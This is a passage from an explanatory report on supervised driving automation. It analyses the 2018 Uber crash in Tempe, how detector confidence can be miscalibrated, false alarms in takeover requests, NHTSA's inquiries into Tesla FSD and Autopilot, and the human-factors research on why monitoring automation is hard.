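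The one-second pause has had a lot of attention, but the braking limits mattered too. Suppose the system had started braking at 1.2 seconds, with the force building up as fast as the rules allowed. By the time of the impact it would have lost this much speed:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 3.6 \text{ m/s} \approx 8 \text{ mph}$$

The car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. It needed to brake harder or start earlier.

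The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving. The two companies said that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brake unit could not choose between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only slightly before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, so the real result might have been worse. However, Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be safe.

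After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. Engineers could correct the faulty rules because they were written in the code. An end-to-end model might never learn a rule as crude as discarding an object's history, but if it did lose track of people in a similar way, there would be no line of code to correct.

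### The operator

An inward-facing camera recorded the operator throughout the drive. The NTSB found that in the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, 34 percent of the time. Macrae reports that, according to the records, the phone was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

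The operator's last look down began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds. She was looking away for nearly all the time the software was switching labels. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

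Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That alert concerned a condition the system could detect. As the crash approached, the system reported no sensor or system failure, and its only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, which left far less time than she had needed to respond earlier.

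Uber relied on the operator to notice everything the system couldn't report. But Macrae found that the company had no formal or automated way of checking whether operators were watching the road, even though attention often lapses during long, uneventful supervision. Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash.

### How a network can be confidently wrong

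Most classifiers produce a confidence score with each label. A system can alert the driver when the score is low, but this safeguard works only if the score is low when the classifier is wrong.

A typical network first calculates a raw score $z$ for each possible label, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the confidence for label $k$, and the sum runs over all the labels. If an object scores 2 for vehicle, 1 for bicycle and 0 for pedestrian, the formula gives 67 percent for vehicle, 24 percent for bicycle and 9 percent for pedestrian. Multiplying every score by three raises vehicle to 95 percent and lowers pedestrian to about 0.2 percent. The confidence in vehicle now looks like near certainty, although the image and the ranking of the labels are the same.

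Ordinary training rewards the network for giving the right label a higher probability on the training images, even when that label already ranks first. Larger scores are an easy way to raise that probability, so training tends to push scores up, and large networks often become overconfident.

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a detector is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 objects it labels with 90 percent confidence have the right label. To measure the mismatch, engineers sort a test set into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

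$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ detections. A low calibration error can hide a dangerous minority of detections because it is an average. For example, a detector might make 10,000 detections, all with 99 percent confidence. In ordinary light there are 9,900, and 99 percent of them are right. The other 100 are in low sun, and only 60 percent of those are right. Overall accuracy is 98.6 percent, so the calibration error is only 0.4 percentage points. But a driver heading into the sun has a detector that is wrong 40 percent of the time and whose confidence is still 99 percent.

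The standard fix is to divide all the scores by a constant, which engineers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on images held back from training. Dividing by three would turn the 95 percent above back into 67 percent. This takes little computation and often works well on images similar to the held-back ones. But it never changes which label scores highest, and the constant may be wrong for fog if the held-back images contain little of it.

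A network that classifies objects gives each of its labels a probability, and these must add up to 100 percent, even when the object is a mattress lying in the road and none of the labels fit. An "other" label helps if the developers trained it on enough strange objects. Networks do the same arithmetic on any camera image, without checking whether it resembles the training data. Engineers have to add such a check, for example by running several separately trained networks and treating disagreement as a warning. This takes more computing power, and the networks may all make the same mistake.

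A missed object is even worse, because the network may produce no label to which it could assign low confidence. If glare hides a car ahead and the network detects nothing, its output can be the same as for an empty road. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example requirement that a car must alert the driver when confidence falls below 0.80. This would not trigger an alert here unless another part of the system estimated how well the cameras could see.

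The Tempe log did contain a clue of this kind. When an object's label changes from vehicle to bicycle to "other" within a few seconds, the software can't identify the object. Uber's software could have simply counted the changes and slowed the car, but it disregarded the object's history each time the label changed.

### A takeover request is a prediction

Some takeover requests are based on known conditions. Uber's cars could operate only on mapped routes, so the system could detect that it was approaching the end of one and alert the operator in advance. But a request that warns of an imminent software mistake is based on a prediction, often made by another learned component. That prediction can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm.

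Because real failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. Take an invented car that has one real failure every 10,000 miles and averages 30 mph. It covers that distance in 333 hours, or 1.2 million seconds. Suppose its alarm detects 90 percent of failures and goes off wrongly in one of every 100,000 seconds, which sounds excellent. In 1.2 million seconds it produces 12 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones. The share of alerts that are real is:

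$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 12} \approx 7\%$$

Someone who drives this car for an hour a day would get a false alarm about once a month and a real one about once a year. The car would fail without an alarm about once every nine years.

Developers can require stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, which reduces false alarms but causes the alarm to miss more failures. The second row below shows a hypothetical change of this kind, and the third shows the original alarm with driving software that is ten times better.

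| Invented case | Failures detected | False alarms per failure | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm | 90% | 12 | 7% |
| Stricter alarm, one false alarm per million seconds | 60% | 1.2 | 33% |
| Original alarm, one failure per 100,000 miles | 90% | 120 | 0.7% |

The stricter alarm is much more believable, but it now misses four in ten failures. In the third row, the car is far safer, yet the driver has even less reason to believe any particular alert, because failures have become rarer while false alarms have stayed constant. A company that improves its driving has to improve its alarm by the same factor to keep the same share of alerts real.

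Another way to remove false alarms is to wait for confirmation. Uber's system did this by pausing for one second, during which the car travelled more than 60 feet. A designer can also make the alert less annoying, but this leaves the false alarms in place and makes a driver less likely to notice a real one.

### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla cars have an alarm of this kind, a "degradation detection system" meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software as part of its move from radar to cameras alone, which began in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise.

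In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into crashes that happened in poor visibility while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) was engaged. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, on March 18, 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions, such as glare, that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

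In these cases, the driving software and the alarm both failed silently. The software did not detect the vehicle, and the alarm did not detect the poor visibility. These errors are not independent when both systems rely on the same cameras.

Tesla began working on an update to the alarm on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though "affected" doesn't mean prevented. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting", eliminates the loss of vision in glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had sent out the alarm update or which cars had it.

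On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked for the alarm's training data, its thresholds, and how often it was right or wrong, both when it sounded and when it stayed silent. It also asked how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Anyone working out a real version of the invented example above would need these measurements. Another request concerns a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras.

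In the letter, NHTSA also says that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and asks why. A company might soften an alert because it sounds too often or rarely requires the driver to act. In either case, a driver looking at the road in glare is less likely to notice a yellow message than a chime. NHTSA also quotes Tesla's advertising, including a post that says FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether this is accurate.

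The public may see little of Tesla's answers to NHTSA's inquiry. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the inquiry's page were either completely redacted or requests from Tesla for redaction. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying these crashes consistently, so the agency thinks some may be missing from the count.

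Electrek, an outlet often critical of Tesla, reported in *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* that NHTSA was looking at six more incidents. The agency's engineering analysis of FSD covers about 3.2 million cars and was still open in mid-October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Such an analysis usually takes up to 18 months and is normally the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

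### Red lights and wrong lanes

Poor visibility gives drivers a reason to be careful, but they have also reported errors at ordinary junctions. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into these errors, PE25012, in October 2025 (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and covers about 2.9 million cars.

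Six of the crashes happened after a Tesla entered a junction against a red light. In at least some of these incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven off before the light changed. This error is hard to supervise because the driver has just watched the car stop correctly. If the car pulls away at a gentle 2 m/s², it travels its first five metres in a little over two seconds. In that time, the driver has to notice the movement, check the light and brake.

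Other reports describe cars crossing double yellow lines, turning into oncoming lanes or trying to enter a road past wrong-way signs. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do, and others that the screen showed the wrong traffic-light colour. NHTSA is examining whether such sudden manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", leaving the driver no real chance to step in. Owners' complaints are unverified and may leave out what the driver was doing. The crash reports are stronger evidence, but they are little help in estimating how often FSD makes these errors without a crash.

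By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and 4 media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. It also requests a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing how the software classified the signals, what movement it planned, what it displayed and when it issued any alert. Such timelines would provide a record like the NTSB table for Tempe, and could show, for example, whether a car misread a red light as green or identified it correctly and went anyway.

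Tesla says the driver must be fully attentive at all times. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reported that the company made no comment when the inquiry opened but updated the software that week. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. An error that recurs in one place is useful to engineers because they can reproduce it, but correcting it doesn't show that the software will handle similar junctions elsewhere.

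Tesla has been slow to provide detailed answers. In January 2026 it said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could manage about 300 a day, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla called the combined demands of several inquiries "unduly burdensome", and NHTSA extended the deadline to late February. The latest official step appears to be NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), which gave the company more time for some answers on March 20. The inquiry remains a preliminary evaluation, one stage behind the visibility case.

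Tesla defends FSD more broadly by citing its crash rate. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, against about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. That would be a large benefit, and a few dozen crashes among millions of cars are compatible with it. But people may use FSD on easier roads, and the figures, like any Level 2 record, reflect the driver's corrections as well as the system's driving.

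### Braking for nothing

NHTSA has also investigated the opposite error. In February 2022 it opened PE22002 after owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars complained of "phantom braking", in which the car suddenly slowed on a clear road with adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or FSD engaged. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 25,900 cars with reported incidents, nearly 4 percent of the 695,000 under investigation. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road.

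The agency identified no collisions and closed the case on June 29, 2026, without requiring any action from Tesla. The cars stayed in their lanes and didn't stop completely, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Tesla had released updates in early 2022 to address the problem, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA noted that complaints had risen around recalls and news coverage, so they are an imperfect measure of how often the cars braked. It also said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

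Thousands of false alarms led to no identified crash, while the visibility inquiry covers only nine crashes, one of them fatal. Drivers feel unnecessary braking immediately and can correct it with one foot, but when the system misses a car in glare, they feel nothing until very late. This would be a reason to accept more false braking in exchange for fewer misses, although sudden braking in dense traffic is also risky, and drivers who find a system irritating may stop using it.

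Two fatal crashes in October 2025, eight months before NHTSA closed the case, complicate its judgement that false braking is a low hazard. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes Teslas that stopped on freeways in Arizona and Florida, where other vehicles hit them and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports indicate that driver assistance was active in each case. The company redacted its descriptions of the crashes, and it is not known why the cars stopped. The software may have braked for no reason, or it may have correctly stopped because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill.

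Both the phantom braking and the poor-visibility crashes may be related to the removal of radar. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data on phantom braking matched the timing of the switch to cameras in 2021, but it doesn't say that the switch caused either problem. Software updates may also link the two problems. If Tesla adjusts the software to brake less often for shadows, the software might also brake less often for real vehicles that look faint in the glare. In question 16 of its July letter, NHTSA requested every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, with the counts of correct and incorrect detections and any trade-offs Tesla observed. Tesla asked for six more weeks to find the supporting studies, and NHTSA (2026) gave it until September 23.

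## Can a person supervise a system that is almost always right?

In most of the failures described so far, the last safeguard was a driver who had to notice a mistake the car had missed. People did this kind of job in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits long before drivers did. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people find it so hard, and researchers still start from her short paper.

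### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers often automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable. But they leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which usually includes emergencies. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Taking over requires practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has only watched for months becomes more like the novice. If the process then responds oddly, this operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

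Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Drivers need the equivalent, called situation awareness, which means perceiving what is in the scene, understanding it and anticipating what happens next. A driver with good situation awareness already knows, for example, that a lorry is coming up fast behind and that the left lane is about to end, while a driver whose mind has been elsewhere has to act on a first glance.

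A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check it. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If the computer weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

A Level 2 driver is in a similar position. The driver can't see how the network has classified a pedestrian and has to infer a mistake from the car's movements. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of malfunctions in such systems, found drivers generally unsuitable as monitors when they had to spot the danger by comparing what the car did with what it should have done. Good automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for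 it, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". For example, a car that steers against a slowly deflating tyre may feel normal until the steering reaches its limit.

Her remedies included regular manual practice, and she thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training because their operators would rarely get to practise. Buyers of Level 2 cars are not required to have any training. She thought the response to failures that develop within seconds had to be automatic, whatever it cost. If an automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

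Drivers have some advantages over operators in plant control rooms. They have more to look at, and most owners still drive manually some of the time, which keeps up their skills. But plant operators had alarms, colleagues and often several minutes to respond.

### Vigilance, complacency and mode confusion

Bainbridge relied on Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, which is sustained attention to something that rarely changes. His subjects watched a clock hand and reported its occasional double jumps. They caught about 85 percent in the first half-hour and about 75 percent after that. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her conclusion goes further than Mackworth's figures, since his subjects still caught most of the jumps, but a driver who missed a quarter of a car's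 dangerous mistakes would still be a poor safeguard.

Steering helps keep a driver's eyes on the road because the driver has to see where to steer. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that this link between gaze and hands breaks down once the car does the steering. In experiments summarised in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems spread their gaze more widely, looked less at the centre of the road and glanced less often at places that matter for safety. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that drivers' minds can also wander, and that they may not intend or notice it.

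Complacency means checking a system less because it has worked well so far. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, and its owner drives 1,000 miles a month. The chance of seeing no mistake in six months is $e^{-0.6}$, or 55 percent. If the car made one every 1,000 miles, the chance would be $e^{-6}$, about 1 in 400. So after six months, most owners of the better car would have seen nothing that gave them a reason to keep watching. Yet by the rule used earlier for test fleets, 6,000 miles without a mistake rule out only a failure rate above about one per 2,000 miles.

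*Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* found that drivers with low trust in the system scanned the road more often but reported a higher mental workload, while those with high trust were more relaxed and spent more time watching videos. It seems unrealistic to ask millions of commuters to stay suspicious of a car that rarely makes a mistake. Manufacturers can also encourage trust. In December 2025, according to Digital Trends, Elon Musk told a questioner that people could send text messages with FSD engaged, depending on the traffic around them.

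Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what the system is doing. Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but not the cruise control, and the car then held its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports this pattern in 55 of the crashes that investigators studied most closely. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel.

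Some of those inputs may have come from drivers trying to comply. Autopilot checked for a driver partly by sensing force on the wheel, so owners got used to nudging it. One owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said "It's very hard to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot" while doing this. The other makes that NHTSA tested let the driver steer, then resumed lane centring automatically. Autopilot instead resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which the agency thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

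### When better software means more crashes

These effects matter because a supervised car crashes only if the software fails and the driver doesn't correct it in time:

$$\text{crashes per mile} = f \times m$$

Here $f$ is the number of dangerous failures per mile and $m$ is the share of them that the driver misses or catches too late. Suppose a car fails once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1 percent of the failures. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. An update makes the software ten times more reliable, but the driver relaxes and misses 20 percent. The car now crashes once every 50,000 miles, which is twice as often.

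| Invented case | Miles per failure | Failures missed | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early software | 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| Ten times better | 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| A hundred times better | 100,000 | 50% | 200,000 |
| A thousand times better | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

All these numbers are invented, and real systems may never pass through a stage like the second row. If software fails a tenth as often, crashes increase only if the share of failures the driver misses rises more than tenfold. Had the driver missed only 5 percent, the update would have halved the crashes. Because the share can't exceed 100 percent, software that is good enough is safer with a sleeping driver than the early version was with an alert one. If there is a dangerous stage, it is the intermediate one, when failures are too rare to keep drivers alert but still common enough that the car needs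 a driver.

Researchers would need to count every dangerous failure, including those that drivers corrected, to estimate $f$. Manufacturers' logs record when drivers overrode the system by braking or steering, but people also do this because the car is too slow or in the wrong lane. Engineers would have to replay each case in simulation to see whether a crash would have followed without the driver's action. They could then estimate $m$ as the share of all dangerous failures that ended in a crash. Researchers would have to follow the same drivers through several updates to find out whether they relax as the software improves.

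Measuring $m$ on clear days and applying it in all conditions would be a mistake. Low sun can hide a stopped lorry from both the driver and the cameras, so drivers may be least likely to catch the software's failures in the conditions where it fails most.

### 956 Autopilot crashes

The largest official review of supervised driving is EA22002, NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. It grew out of an inquiry the agency opened in August 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked at the roadside. The agency reviewed 956 crashes through August 2023 in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use.

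NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) set aside 489 of 956 Tesla crashes, for reasons including too little data, a different driver at fault, or Autopilot not having been on. Its tally of crash types shows that the 489 also include 75 crashes with an early version of FSD. In 145 of the remaining 467 crashes, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road, and in 111 the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

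For 109 frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was in view for at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 65 mph to travel nearly 480 feet. In the 135 incidents where vehicle logs showed what the driver did, 82 percent of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78 percent didn't steer or steered less than a second before it. NHTSA gives the example of a Model Y that hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. The agency thought an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it.

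This is strong evidence that many drivers were not paying attention when they crashed, but it can't provide a value for $m$ because it includes only crashes. If a driver looked up and braked for a stopped fire engine, the agency received no report. People driving without automation also run into things they had five seconds to see, and the review doesn't report how often.

The reporting was also uneven. Tesla learned of crashes mainly when an airbag or similar device had gone off and the car still had a working antenna and a mobile signal. Airbags go off in only about 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Many other manufacturers rely on customers to report crashes, so comparing the number of reports would make Tesla look worse than it is. The agency says it didn't base its case on such a comparison and also looked at how each crash unfolded. For the newer 510 of the 956 crashes,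 it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

These problems affect the design finding less, because engineers could check it by driving the cars. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with unusually permissive automation. Drivers could satisfy the system's checks and still crash. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver isn't in control, while other carmakers used words such as "assist" and "team".

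### The recall and its follow-up

The whole review predates recall 23V838, which Tesla filed on December 12, 2023, for 2,031,220 cars in the United States. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis. The recall update made the alerts larger and moved them higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y. It also required drivers to pay more attention just after switching Autopilot on, and near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. To reduce mode confusion, Tesla added an optional setting that makes turning the wheel cancel cruise control as well as Autosteer, so that the car slows noticeably.

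NHTSA closed EA22002 on April 25, 2024, and on the same day opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental cancellations. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records no injuries. The update didn't eliminate the problem, but without the miles driven it's impossible to tell whether the crash rate fell. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for those miles week by week, with and without the update, and for the number of hands-on-wheel warnings.

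The agency also had more specific doubts. The anti-confusion setting was off by default in cars that received the update after sale, and the agency's testers could change it while driving. When they covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the new checks after releasing them. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. His criticism gets some support from the fact that the safeguard was optional and drivers could turn it off while driving.

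By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars, almost 99 percent, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it doesn't show whether the update keeps drivers attentive. The follow-up inquiry is meant to determine that, and it has not produced a public answer. A timeline that Digital Trends published in October 2026 lists the opening of the inquiry but no result.

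### Eyes on the road, and still a crash

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), a study involving Volvo researchers, suggests that making drivers watch the road isn't enough to prevent crashes. The study tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. Seventy-six of them supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes while following another car. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or garbage bag that the automation did nothing to avoid.

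Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 percent, crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true figure for similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 percent. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their own duty to supervise it, and had reminded them to pay attention. Some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, but requiring drivers to hold it made no difference to how they responded. Everyone who crashed had reported high trust in the system.

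Victor and colleagues propose that these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it, because it had driven faultlessly for half an hour. By the time they realised that the car wasn't going to brake, it was too late. This goes beyond the vigilance problem, since a person can be wide awake, see the hazard and still not understand that they need to act.

The 28 percent may not apply to public roads. People on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them come to harm, and driving over a garbage bag does little damage. The drivers did react sooner to the stationary car. On the other hand, they had supervised the system for only half an hour, whereas an owner may do so for years. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead.

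### Do partially automated cars crash less?

Supervised automation could still be worth having if the software prevents more crashes than inattention causes. Insurance claims offer one way to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined claims for BMW and Mini cars from model years 2013 to 2017. Cars with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. For cars that also had adaptive cruise control, the reduction was 25 percent. Adding BMW's partial automation, which also steers, brought no further reduction that the researchers could distinguish from chance. The results for Nissan were similar.

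These claims come from insurers that cover 85 percent of the country's private vehicles, but they don't show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was on. *Convenience or safety system* (2024) addressed the lack of road data by using police reports to compare crashes per mile on motorways and similar roads, where drivers are meant to use these systems. It counted only the rear-end and lane-departure crashes that the systems might prevent. BMWs with partial automation did no better than those with only lane departure prevention.

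Nissan Rogues with partial automation crashed less on those roads, but they also crashed less on roads with limits of 35 mph or below, where their drivers would hardly ever have switched it on. So something else probably explains at least part of the difference, perhaps the kind of people who buy the better-equipped version. The same comparison is worth making for any manufacturer's claim that its system prevents crashes, including claims based on the mileage figures Tesla publishes.

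The lack of a measurable benefit doesn't prove that there is none. Owners may have used the systems too little to affect the totals, or the gains and losses may have cancelled out, which is possible given the arithmetic above. Both systems are also old and far less capable than those on sale in 2026. The evidence of a benefit is stronger for emergency braking, which acts by itself while the driver keeps driving.

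A 2021 study by Reagan and colleagues gives some evidence of how drivers' behaviour changes with time. Volunteers borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. When they used the system that steers, they were more likely to take their hands off the wheel or do something else with them in the second part of the trial than in the first. Bainbridge would have predicted a change in this direction, though four weeks with a borrowed car is a short time.

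### Watching the driver

Cars monitor their drivers in two main ways. A torque sensor in the steering column measures the twisting force on the wheel, which the software uses to infer whether someone is holding it. A camera tracks the driver's head and eyes, and the software estimates where the driver is looking.

| | Torque sensor | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Force on the steering wheel | Direction of the head and eyes |
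| Can pass as attentive | A driver reading a phone with one hand on the wheel | A driver who looks ahead but is thinking of something else |
| Can raise a false alarm | A light, steady grip | A glance at a mirror or side road |
| Can stop working | When a weight hangs on the wheel | When something covers the lens or the eyes |

Manufacturers publish little about how often either method is wrong. Even a monitor that measures correctly may not make drivers more attentive, because they may learn how long they have before the next warning and what will silence it. Bainbridge described a similar problem in plants that made operators keep a log to stay alert, observing that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

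A camera comes closer to measuring attention, and Tesla has used one as its main driver monitor since 2024. But Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the camera check doesn't activate in poor light, when the lens is covered, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep, at about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway with two children in the car. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers. Such videos can't show how common the problem is, because they leave out the drivers who stay awake.

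Just before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove past the cones and flares of a motorway closure and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. When Digital Trends reported on the crash, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact, though the car's logs may show whether it was. If the driver's account is right, the software failed to respond to the closure and the driver-monitoring system failed to deal with a sleeping driver.

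Investigators found that the driver in the fatal Tesla crash in Katy, Texas, had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). On that evidence, the crash doesn't belong with those in which a driver failed to correct the software. An override can result from mode confusion, as it did with Autosteer, but the finding alone doesn't show whether this driver meant to override FSD.

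UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, sets driver-monitoring requirements for Level 2 systems. It applies in the many countries that use UN vehicle rules, including those in Europe, but not in the United States. The car must monitor the driver's hands and gaze. Above 10 km/h, it must tell drivers to look back at the road once they have looked away for five seconds. If they don't respond, the warnings must get stronger, and eventually the car must bring itself to a stop. Manufacturers also may not mislead customers about what the system can do.

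At 130 km/h a car travels about 180 metres in five seconds. In 50 of the 109 Autopilot crashes that investigators could measure, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, so a driver could have looked away the whole time it was visible without triggering the warning. The Tempe operator's last look down also lasted about five seconds. Regulators could choose a shorter limit, but then the car would more often warn drivers who were checking a junction or looking for a street sign, and drivers learn to ignore warnings that come too often. No limit on looking away would have helped the 21 people on the test track, who were already looking at the object when they hit it.

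## How quickly and how well do drivers take over?

A driver who responds to a problem must still do several things before the car is safely under control. Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling along a motorway at 120 km/h while its driver reads a message on a phone. The car detects a closed lane ahead and sounds a chime as a takeover request. The driver has to notice the chime, look up, understand what is wrong and decide whether to brake or change lanes, then put down the phone, return hands and feet to the controls, and brake or steer. If this takes three seconds, the car travels 100 metres in that time.

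### Touching the wheel is not control

The steps can overlap or happen out of order, since a startled driver may grab the wheel before seeing the closed lane. Researchers therefore record several times, including when drivers first glance away from the phone, first look at the road, and put their hands back on the wheel. The most common measure is takeover time, which runs from the request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention.

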